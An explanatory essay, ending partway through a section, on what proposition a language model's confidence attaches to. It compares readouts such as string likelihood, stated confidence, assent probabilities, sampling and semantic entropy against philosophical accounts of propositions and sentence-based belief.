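# What proposition does a language model's confidence attach to?

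## What it means to say a model is confident that something is true

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers often report a model's confidence in an answer as a number, such as 80% confidence that Paris is the capital of France. If someone asks "What is the capital of France?", the model may output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), who use this example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that the model's word-by-word probabilities do not directly give a confidence in the answer. The 80% might be confidence in one of those exact wordings, in whatever the wordings have in common, or in a claim about France that implies other claims, such as that France has a capital.

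### How a sentence gets a probability

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". To generate text, the software typically picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

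A string is an exact sequence of characters or tokens, whatever it means, and it gets its probability by multiplication. Write x for the question and s for an answer made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ. Then

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. No factor exceeds 1, so the product shrinks as the string grows. Two words at 0.8 each give 0.64. Fifty of them give about 0.000014, as Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate, and nobody would conclude from this that the model doubts the fifty-word sentence.

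Wording causes trouble as well as length, because a model can split its probability among several strings that give the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine a model that answers the question about France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The two strings that name Paris add up to 0.9. Confidence figures of 50% and 90% are both calculated correctly, but the first is the probability of the single string "Paris" and the second is the probability of that answer in either wording.

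Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the nth root of their product), which brings the fifty-word sentence back to 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. This correction doesn't fix the split between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which arises because the same answer can be worded in two ways.

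### Propositions, credences and calibration

In philosophy, a proposition is what two people share when they believe the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* uses the term for the things people believe, doubt or hope, which are also the things that are true or false in the first instance. Propositions must also be sharable, so a particular speaker's utterance cannot be one. The standard motivating example is translation. A German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" have said the same thing in different sentences, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), that thing is the proposition. This definition does not settle when two sentences express the same proposition. A rule that settles it is a rule of individuation.

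A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today, who thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Chalmers argues that AI safety requires knowing a system's attitudes to whole propositions, not just which concepts are active in it. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

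A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, so inferring a model's credences from its output probabilities requires a principle connecting the two. Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences, but Keeling and Street make a good case that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of claims, and it is a fairly weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, even though the forecast contains no information specific to that day.

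### Ways of getting a number out of a model

A readout is a procedure that gets a confidence number from a model. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dozens of readouts into families by whether they use the model's own statements, its token probabilities, the agreement among its answers, or the grouping of those answers by meaning. Five readouts matter most for working out what proposition a confidence is about.

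String likelihood is the probability of the answer's tokens, computed as above, with or without the correction for length. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not give to outsiders.

Another method turns the claim into a question with a one-word reply. The researcher gives the model "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and takes the probability that the next token is "True" as the model's confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees a question and its own full answer, then chooses between lettered options. Its confidence is the probability of the letter that stands for "True". More careful versions also count "yes", "sure" and other forms of assent.

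A stated percentage is simpler to obtain, because the researcher asks the model for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a prompt that asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). It is less clear how the model produces such a number, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two explanations. The number might just reflect the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it might come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the second explanation is right, the number could carry information about the answer's content that the probability of its wording lacks.

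To measure confidence by the share of sampled answers, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. In Keeling and Street's examples, if "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 trials, the confidence is about 95%. If it comes back in 40, with Quentin Tarantino in 25 and Sofia Coppola in 35, the confidence is about 40%. Keeling and Street warn that the user sets a parameter called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the software draws tokens. The user can therefore make the answers agree more or less without changing anything inside the model. The researcher must also decide which outputs count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread over different meanings, includes that decision in its procedure.

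A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates a model's confidence from its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, rather than from its output. Researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and train the classifier to separate the true statements from the false. They then treat its score on a new statement as the model's confidence that the statement is true.

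### One question, several numbers

If these procedures all measured one quantity, their results should roughly agree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much a single readout can change. They took five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, kept each model's answer fixed, and measured the length-corrected probability of that answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt.

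Part of that rise comes from scoring an answer in the context where the model generated it. Answers generated in that context scored 0.187 higher there than answers the same model had given under another prompt, while the two sets scored almost the same after the bare question. Moving from the bare question to that context also raised the probability that a right answer outscored a wrong one from 0.568, not much better than chance, to 0.757.

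Different readouts of a model's confidence can disagree widely. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and probes on five Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The samples and the probes agreed moderately in most cases, but that agreement is not very reassuring because the team had trained the probes to predict whether the samples would disagree, rather than whether an answer was true.

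Three ways of asking models for their confidence gave results that were at most weakly correlated. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, then for one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and then offered a bet that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for passing. The highest correlation between any two of these measures was 0.247, and the correlation between the number and the bet was slightly negative. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. These are small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well be more consistent, though Kim and Kang found that the effect they reported persisted in models of up to 72 billion.

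The readouts may disagree because the model has a single credence that most of them measure poorly, or because they measure confidence in different things. String likelihood is about "Paris" as a continuation of a particular text, while the stated percentage is about whether a proposed answer is correct. The rule we use to decide when two propositions are the same determines whether these readouts have one target or two, and whether their disagreement is a fault.

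### When two sentences count as one proposition

Under the strictest rule, two sentences express the same proposition only if they are the same sequence of characters, so a model has a separate confidence in each of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

A looser rule groups outputs that have the same meaning in context. Kuhn and colleagues observe that the word "Paris" on its own does not assert anything about France, but as a reply to the question about the capital, it means the same as the full sentence. Given the question, the rule therefore counts the three outputs as one answer.

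Under the last rule, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. A possible world is the philosophers' term for a complete way things could have been. Many philosophers then identify the proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true.

The table compares "Paris is the capital of France" with four other sentences and shows whether each expresses the same proposition.

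| Sentence | Same string | Same meaning | True in the same possible situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "France's capital is Paris" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Translation: "Paris est la capitale de la France" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Double negation: "It is not the case that Paris is not the capital of France" | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Logical consequence: "France has a capital" | No | No | No, but true wherever the original is true |

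The double negation is hard to classify under the meaning rule. Kuhn and colleagues treat two sentences as having the same meaning when each follows from the other, and by that test, under standard logic, the double negation means the same as the original. On the structured account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition has parts that correspond to the words of the sentence, so the double negation would contain two negations that the original lacks. Ordinary usage does not clearly favor either account. The encyclopedia's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives a more familiar example. "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing" are true in the same situations, but people who hear the first are more inclined to expect a good outcome. In another of its examples, "Snow is white" and "The proposition that snow is white is true" also hold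 in the same situations, though only the second is about a proposition. This is similar to the difference between asking a model whether Paris is the capital and asking it whether the answer "Paris" is correct.

The possible-situations rule merges many sentences that are not paraphrases. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so under this rule "1+1=2" and "There is no greatest natural number" express the same proposition, and nobody could believe one without believing the other. The rule also links credences in different propositions. France has a capital in every world where Paris is its capital, and a set of worlds is at least as probable as any smaller set it contains. A credence of 0.9 that Paris is the capital of France therefore requires a credence of at least 0.9 that France has a capital.

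Suppose a readout gives 0.9 for the original sentence and 0.7 for its double negation. Under the string rule, the two sentences express different propositions, and the model may have a different credence in each. Under the possible-situations rule, they express the same proposition, so either the model is inconsistent or the readout has failed to measure what it believes.

Much of the practical work on whether to trust language models depends on this choice. The imaginary model's "Paris" belongs among the 50% answers if each wording counts separately and among the 90% answers if they count together, so a claim that the model is calibrated depends on how the wordings are counted. Lie detection compares what a model asserts with what it believes, so it requires a way to tell when the two concern the same proposition. People who try to elicit latent knowledge, meaning what a model represents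 about matters its questioner cannot check, need to know whether a truthful answer to one question also settles its rewordings and consequences. In honesty training, a model could learn to produce calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, so a trainer who wants it to report its own credences has to know what those credences attach to.

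## The view that confidence attaches to sentences

The simplest view is that a model's confidence attaches to an exact sentence. A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and every method of measuring its confidence starts from a particular wording. A true-or-false prompt contains the sentence in question, a request for a percentage has to use some phrasing, and a truth probe scores activations that come from a written statement. None of these methods presents a model with the proposition that Paris is the capital of France apart from a sentence that expresses it.

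### Sentences as the objects of belief

Some philosophers held this view about people long before there were language models. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, proposed replacing "w believes that ..." with "w believes-true '...'", with a quoted sentence in the gap. He wanted to do without propositions because he thought nobody had a clear rule for telling when two of them were the same, whereas quoted sentences are much easier to tell apart. Philosophers commonly used logical equivalence as the rule for propositions, but Quine argued that it leads to a contradiction when combined with the logic of *Principia Mathematica*.

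In one of Quine's examples, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and believes he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he saw once at the beach and believes is not a spy. The two are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "The man seen at the beach is a spy" are different sentences, so Ralph can accept one and reject the other without contradicting himself.

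Quine thought a believer doesn't have to understand the sentence. He considered it unnatural but not wrong to describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse "fearing true" an English sentence.

Jerry Fodor held that the sentences are in the thinker's mind. On his theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence with that meaning in a mental language, often called Mentalese. Fodor thought these mental sentences express propositions, while Hartry Field accepted the sentences and their meanings but did without propositions.

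### Logical induction

The best technical argument for putting credences on sentences comes from uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does. Since a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2 before doing any calculation. But anyone who hasn't worked out the digit is reasonably unsure of it.

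"Logical Induction" gives every sentence of a formal language its own number and revises the numbers day by day. Each number is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Most people can see at once that 1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones to tell whether a much longer sum of ones is even. Until someone counts, the price of the longer sentence can stay well away from both $0 and $1.

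A sentence and its double negation also have separate prices, which may differ for a while. Suppose that a share in "Paris is the capital of France" costs 90 cents and a share in its double negation costs 70 cents. In one strategy that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the number of shares traded equals the price gap in dollars, here 0.2. The trader sells 0.2 of a share in the more expensive sentence for 18 cents and buys 0.2 of a share in the cheaper one for 14 cents. Shares in the two sentences pay the same whatever turns out to be true, so the trader keeps 4 cents at no risk. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with a limited (polynomial) amount of computation can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices, though they call their algorithm impractical. They also prove that the prices satisfy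 the probability axioms in the limit, after endless revision.

On the sentence view, a reasoner can have credences while still working toward coherence, which is an advantage of the view. It doesn't show that a language model's credences are becoming more coherent, since no trader is correcting them.

Logical induction also helps with the old objection that paradoxes return once belief is a property of sentences, because a sentence can be about itself. *A Sentential Theory* (1992) lists this among the standard criticisms. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price it is true and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. They avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one must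 then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

To apply any of this to a language model, someone has to get from the probability of the next token to a credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a method that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. (Whether a model needs training for truth before it has beliefs at all is a separate question, which they also discuss.) They start from the probability that the model answers "yes":

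cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Suppose the question is "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?" and "yes" gets 0.45. This figure is too low, because the model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the strings that express assent, a set they call AS:

as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summed over every s in AS

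If the other forms of assent total 0.09, as(p) is 0.54. That is still too low, because the model may not answer the question at all. It might reply that, as an AI language model, it cannot address issues of this nature. Say such evasions take up 0.40 of the probability. The remaining 0.06 goes to "no", "never" and other forms of dissent, and its total is ds(p). The evasions reveal nothing about how strongly the model believes that Paris is the capital, so the final definition leaves them out:

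cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" for practical work. If "yes" alone gets 0.45 and "no" alone gets 0.04, the credence is 0.45/0.49, or about 0.92. The definition is also awkward when evasion is common. A model that evades 99% of the time, with 0.009 for assent and 0.001 for dissent, gets the same credence of 0.90, though this is calculated from only 1% of the probability.

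Hofweber and colleagues don't count replies such as "I am quite sure that p" as assent, because they want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. They could not ask this cleanly if those expressions helped to define the credence. Keeling and Street, who examine the same ratio under the name "normalised bridge principle", think the omission is arbitrary, because "probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. They also see no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably" into a single number. Hofweber and colleagues have a sensible reason for the omission, but it means that a model that nearly always answers "probably" gets a credence based on the few occasions when it doesn't.

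Measuring a model's credence in a negation takes a separate question, because the definition doesn't require assent to "Paris is not the capital of France" to equal dissent from "Paris is the capital of France". A model could therefore have credence 0.90 in the claim and 0.30 in its negation. Hofweber and colleagues would see this as a flaw in the model's rationality, not in their definition.

They also write that the method applies "to any proposition p uniformly". But the prompt contains a sentence in place of p, and the model may well give different probabilities for "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?" and "Is it the case that France's capital is Paris?" If it does, the formula assigns two credences to one proposition. Keeling and Street make this point with "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and object that any principle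 of this kind arbitrarily favors one of several equivalent questions.

A researcher could declare one wording official, which is the arbitrary choice that Keeling and Street object to. Averaging over wordings would be less arbitrary but requires a rule for which wordings belong together. The numbers might also agree across wordings, but only experiments on rewording can settle that. The formula needs no repair if p stands for a sentence, which seems the best way to read it. The Minimal Assent Connection groups the model's replies by meaning, so that "yes" and "indeed" count together, but it keeps the wording of the question fixed.

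### Many wordings for one answer

An early objection to using string probabilities as confidence came from multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Bathtub" takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may get a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option was "U.S. of A."

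Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", so that an answer doesn't score lower just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But on the easier part of another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

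According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from strings outside the list cannot change a model's choice if those strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If "Puddle" has 0.55, "Whirlpool bath" 0.30 and all unlisted strings together 0.10, then adding the whole 0.10 to "Whirlpool bath" raises it only to 0.40, and the model still chooses "Puddle".

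There is a strong objection to treating the probability that a model writes a sentence as its confidence that the sentence is true. Complete answers exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But sentences can be true together, and someone may be nearly certain both that a bathtub would do and that a whirlpool bath would. A defender of the sentence view can accept this and instead measure assent, the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked about each sentence. "Is it the case that he could use a whirlpool bath?" and the same question about a bathtub are separate prompts, so "yes" can get 0.95 after each. The probability of assent is still divided among replies such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", which is why Hofweber and colleagues have to add those up.

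### One wording for many propositions

A string can also express several propositions. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses the example "Where is the bank?", which might be about a financial institution or the edge of a river. A model may answer confidently on one reading and overlook the other, and we can't tell from the string alone which reading its confidence applies to.

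Their experiments suggest that models represent ambiguity internally. They took ambiguous sentences and rewrites that removed the ambiguity, and subtracted the average activations for the clear versions from those for the ambiguous ones. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations made it more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous, and the shift was larger for sentences that were in fact ambiguous. The effect was weak, and adding the direction could cause errors. In one case, a model judged a question about the birth of the current Dalai Lama slightly ambiguous, although "current" settles who is meant. Still, if a model does represent whether a string has more than one reading, its confidence could probably be about something other than the string.

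Words like "here" and "now" cause a harder problem. "It is raining here now" is true in some places and at some times and false in others. Calibration compares confidence with truth, and this string has no truth value of its own. The usual reply is to restrict the view to sentences that spell out the place, the time and the speaker, such as "It is raining in Bergen at noon on 3 March 2026". Another option for language models is to count the whole preceding conversation as part of the string, which often settles what "here" refers to and which bank is meant. But hardly any two conversations are identical, so a model would almost never have the same belief in two of them. This option also fails whenever the conversation doesn't mention the place or the date.

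### Speakers of different languages

If people believe only the sentences they accept, the German speaker who accepts "Schnee ist weiss" and the English speaker who accepts "Snow is white" have no belief in common. Likewise, a model that answers in both languages would have a separate confidence in each sentence, and it would not be inconsistent even if the two differed greatly.

Quine's version avoids this result because a believer need not know the language of the sentence. An English reporter can describe both people as believing-true "Snow is white". But that sentence is the right one for the German speaker because it means the same as the sentence that speaker accepts. The reporter therefore relies on sameness of meaning, which Quine hoped to do without.

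Alonzo Church used translation to argue that reports about sentences differ in content from ordinary reports of belief. His argument applies to "w believes that there are unicorns" and "w believes the proposition meant by 'There are unicorns' in English". If both are translated into German, with the quoted English words left as they are, a German who knows no English can understand the first translation and still be unable to infer the second. Quine conceded that the two reports are not strictly equivalent, but held that it was enough for them to be true or false together. That is probably enough for reporting a model's confidence too. Quine was more troubled by having to mention a language at all, since it is unclear when to count two languages rather than one.

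### Sentences in an inner code

Most of these objections assume that the sentence is in a language people speak, such as English or German, but Fodor's inner sentences need not be. A model that reads "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" might form the same internal representation from both, and its confidence would attach to that. "Where is the bank?" might produce either of two representations, depending on how the model interprets "bank". But an inner code wouldn't remove every dependence on context. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describes a view on which a Mentalese word for "here" denotes different places as the thinker moves. The word keeps the same character, which is the philosopher David Kaplan's term for the rule that determines what a word denotes in each context.

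Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence depends on more than wording. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to new prompts. They found that it does help for highly capable models. This counts against the idea that a model has a separate, unrelated confidence for every prompt, but it leaves open whether the hidden quantity attaches to anything built like a sentence. Chalmers points out that a mouse's map of its surroundings can be true or false even though it has no sentence structure.

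Daniel Dennett gave a different reason to doubt that beliefs require inner sentences. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for beating the program, but nothing in the program stood for that sentence. Fodor responded by limiting his theory to beliefs that play an active part in thinking. People believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they need no inner sentence about it until someone raises the question. Reading out a model's confidence always raises the question, so the model may form the relevant representation only when prompted. The number would then measure the model's state after the question, not a belief it already had.

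An inner code also needs its own rule for when two internal states count as the same sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposed rule has won wide agreement. The most popular approach compares the roles the states play in the thinker's computations. If every difference in role counts, no two thinkers share an inner sentence, and a model might not even share one with an earlier version of itself. If only some differences count, nobody has a principled way to choose which, except for logical words such as "and".

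Another approach groups inner sentences by what their parts refer to, but this counts some different beliefs as the same. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, yet people can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A better rule would have to group sentences by something finer than reference but still tied to meaning. Inner sentences grouped in that way would serve much the same purpose as the propositions they were supposed to replace.

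## The view that confidence attaches to what paraphrases share

On this view, differences in wording are noise, and confidence attaches to the answer that the wordings convey. Someone who asks a model for the capital of France doesn't care whether it replies "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", because the two sentences are true or false together. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that a model that splits its probability between the two is not uncertain in any important sense. In practice, researchers represent the answer by a paraphrase class, a set of strings grouped because they mean the same thing.

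Kuhn and colleagues compare their imaginary model, which divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with one that gives the same three probabilities to "Paris", "Rome" and "London". A measure that uses only the probabilities of strings assigns both models the same uncertainty, although the first puts most of its probability on one city and the second splits most of its probability almost evenly between two.

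### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes, in nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. The researcher samples several answers to one question and groups two together if each entails the other, given the question. The researcher then adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals. To test for entailment, the researcher uses either a small classifier trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, or a general language model prompted to do so.

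Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.20. The entropy over strings is

−(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 1.32 nats

The first three strings entail one another as answers to this question. A rule that assigns each output string to one answer class is a collapsing function, written B. Here B sends the first three strings to the class Paris and the fourth to the class Lyon. The probability of a class c is the total for its strings:

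p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every s with B(s) = c

Paris therefore gets 0.80 and Lyon 0.20, and the entropy over meanings is

−(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 0.50 nats

Counting the three wordings of "Paris" as one answer raises the model's top confidence from 0.40 to 0.80. When the answer is Paris, the wordings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, with an entropy of 1.02 nats. Since the answer is Paris 80% of the time, uncertainty about how to word it contributes 0.82 nats to the total uncertainty over strings. That total is exactly the sum of uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about its wording. But the same arithmetic works for any grouping, even one by first letter, so it can't show that grouping by meaning is right.

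A model has too many possible outputs to list, so researchers usually sample about ten answers. If they can't see the token probabilities, they estimate the probability of each class by its share of the answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that a sample this small misses rare answers, so on average it underestimates the entropy and makes the model look more certain than it is.

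The usual test of such a measure is whether it separates right answers from wrong ones. The test is scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Semantic calibration, which is calibration measured after grouping, concerns whether the 0.80 itself is accurate. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings (even with a correction for length), and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

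This is decent evidence that grouping removes something irrelevant to truth. The method is meant for arbitrary errors. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case its semantic entropy will be zero. This is not an objection to the view, since people can also be confident and wrong.

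Models' hidden states also provide some evidence for this view. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states to predict whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. The classifiers worked even on the state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They also generalized to new question sets better than classifiers trained to predict whether answers were correct. So the model's state seems to contain information about how much its answers will differ in meaning. But a general signal that the question is hard might produce the same result, because hard questions tend to get more varied answers.

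### Who decides which answers are the same

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four places to look for a language model's uncertainty: the updates its components make, its hidden states, its token probabilities and the distribution over meanings. Only the last requires something from outside the model, a relation that specifies which outputs mean the same. They warn that the measurement is only as faithful as the implementation of that relation. The 0.80 for Paris therefore depends on both the model and the judge.

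The usual judges make some bad mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested several of them on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. One set paired a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris.", with a much wordier sentence giving the same answer. Entailment models gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. Another set paired a correct answer with a copy that changed only the key fact. A general sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, gave these contradictory answers a mean similarity of 0.91, presumably because they share a topic and most of their words.

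Those pairs were chosen to be difficult, and the averages are not error rates. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their entailment classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. McCabe and colleagues found that entailment methods agreed with a human on 80 to 89% of pairs. But ten answers make 45 pairs, and a classifier with 90% accuracy would get four or five of them wrong.

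Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to detect when two texts give the same answer to a question. They sampled many answers from a model and had a second model mark each as correct or incorrect. Each training example combined two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. Training pushed the similarity between the two correct answers above the similarity between one of them and the incorrect answer, by a margin of 0.2. A wrong answer often resembles the right one in everything but the key fact, so the encoder had to learn to attend to that fact.

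They then used this comparison in seven existing uncertainty measures and tested each on 18 combinations of model and question set, some with images. It improved 120 of the 126 results. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 with the old comparisons to 0.76 with the new one, and plain semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The 0.610 is far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues report. The models and questions differ, but the choice of judge may also explain part of the gap, since Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their tests rather than a small entailment classifier.

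The new comparison is relative to a question. "Paris" and "It's Paris, the city on the Seine" give the same answer to the question about the capital, though the second adds a claim about a river. They share an answer, which is less than a whole proposition. Including the question also helps slightly in practice. When Hoche and colleagues retrained the encoder on answers alone, the mean AUROC of their best method fell from 0.759 to 0.742, with a drop in all 18 combinations.

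Hoche and colleagues also built their training data on the assumption that all correct answers to a question form one class. That assumption is harmless when the question asks for the capital of France, but it is false for "Name a continent on Earth", where "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct and differ in meaning. McCabe and colleagues collected 131 questions of this kind, including one that asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven and has hundreds of correct answers. The encoder would learn from such questions to treat any two correct answers as the same. However, Hoche and colleagues report that it also groups repeated copies of the same false answer, so it has learned more than how to recognize correct answers.

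Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct way to group answers by meaning. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) assumes that each answer has a true but hidden meaning and treats the judge's verdicts as noisy evidence about it. *Calibrated?* (2026), which applies semantic entropy to medical answers, holds that the method needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. Its prompt asks a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for amoxicillin and ampicillin, which are different drugs in the same class. If the model being tested recommends each half the time, it counts as certain of a penicillin under the first instruction and as evenly split between two treatments under the second. A rough grouping may be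 good enough for flagging unreliable answers, but it leaves open what the model is confident of.

Grouping paraphrases also requires deciding how to treat hedges. The grouping prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore them, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts as the same answer as "Paris is the capital of France." This treats "I guess" as a sign of how strongly the speaker believes the answer, not as part of the answer. That seems right, but mutual entailment alone would not give this result, because strictly speaking, someone's guess that Paris is the capital doesn't entail that it is.

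### Chains of near-synonyms and differences of detail

Sorting answers into classes by meaning requires sameness of meaning to be transitive, so that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Near-synonyms break this rule. Someone might accept that "passable" and "decent" say the same about a film, and likewise "decent" and "good", "good" and "very good", and "very good" and "excellent", but "passable" and "excellent" clearly differ. A judge that required exact mutual entailment would avoid the problem, because that relation is transitive, but it would also separate many sentences that people ordinarily treat as paraphrases.

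Similarity scores have the same problem. When Hoche and colleagues need hard classes, they count two answers as the same if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above 0.5. If three answers have vectors in a plane, each 50 degrees from the next, neighboring answers count as the same because their similarity is 0.64. The two outer answers don't, because their vectors are 100 degrees apart and have a similarity of −0.17.

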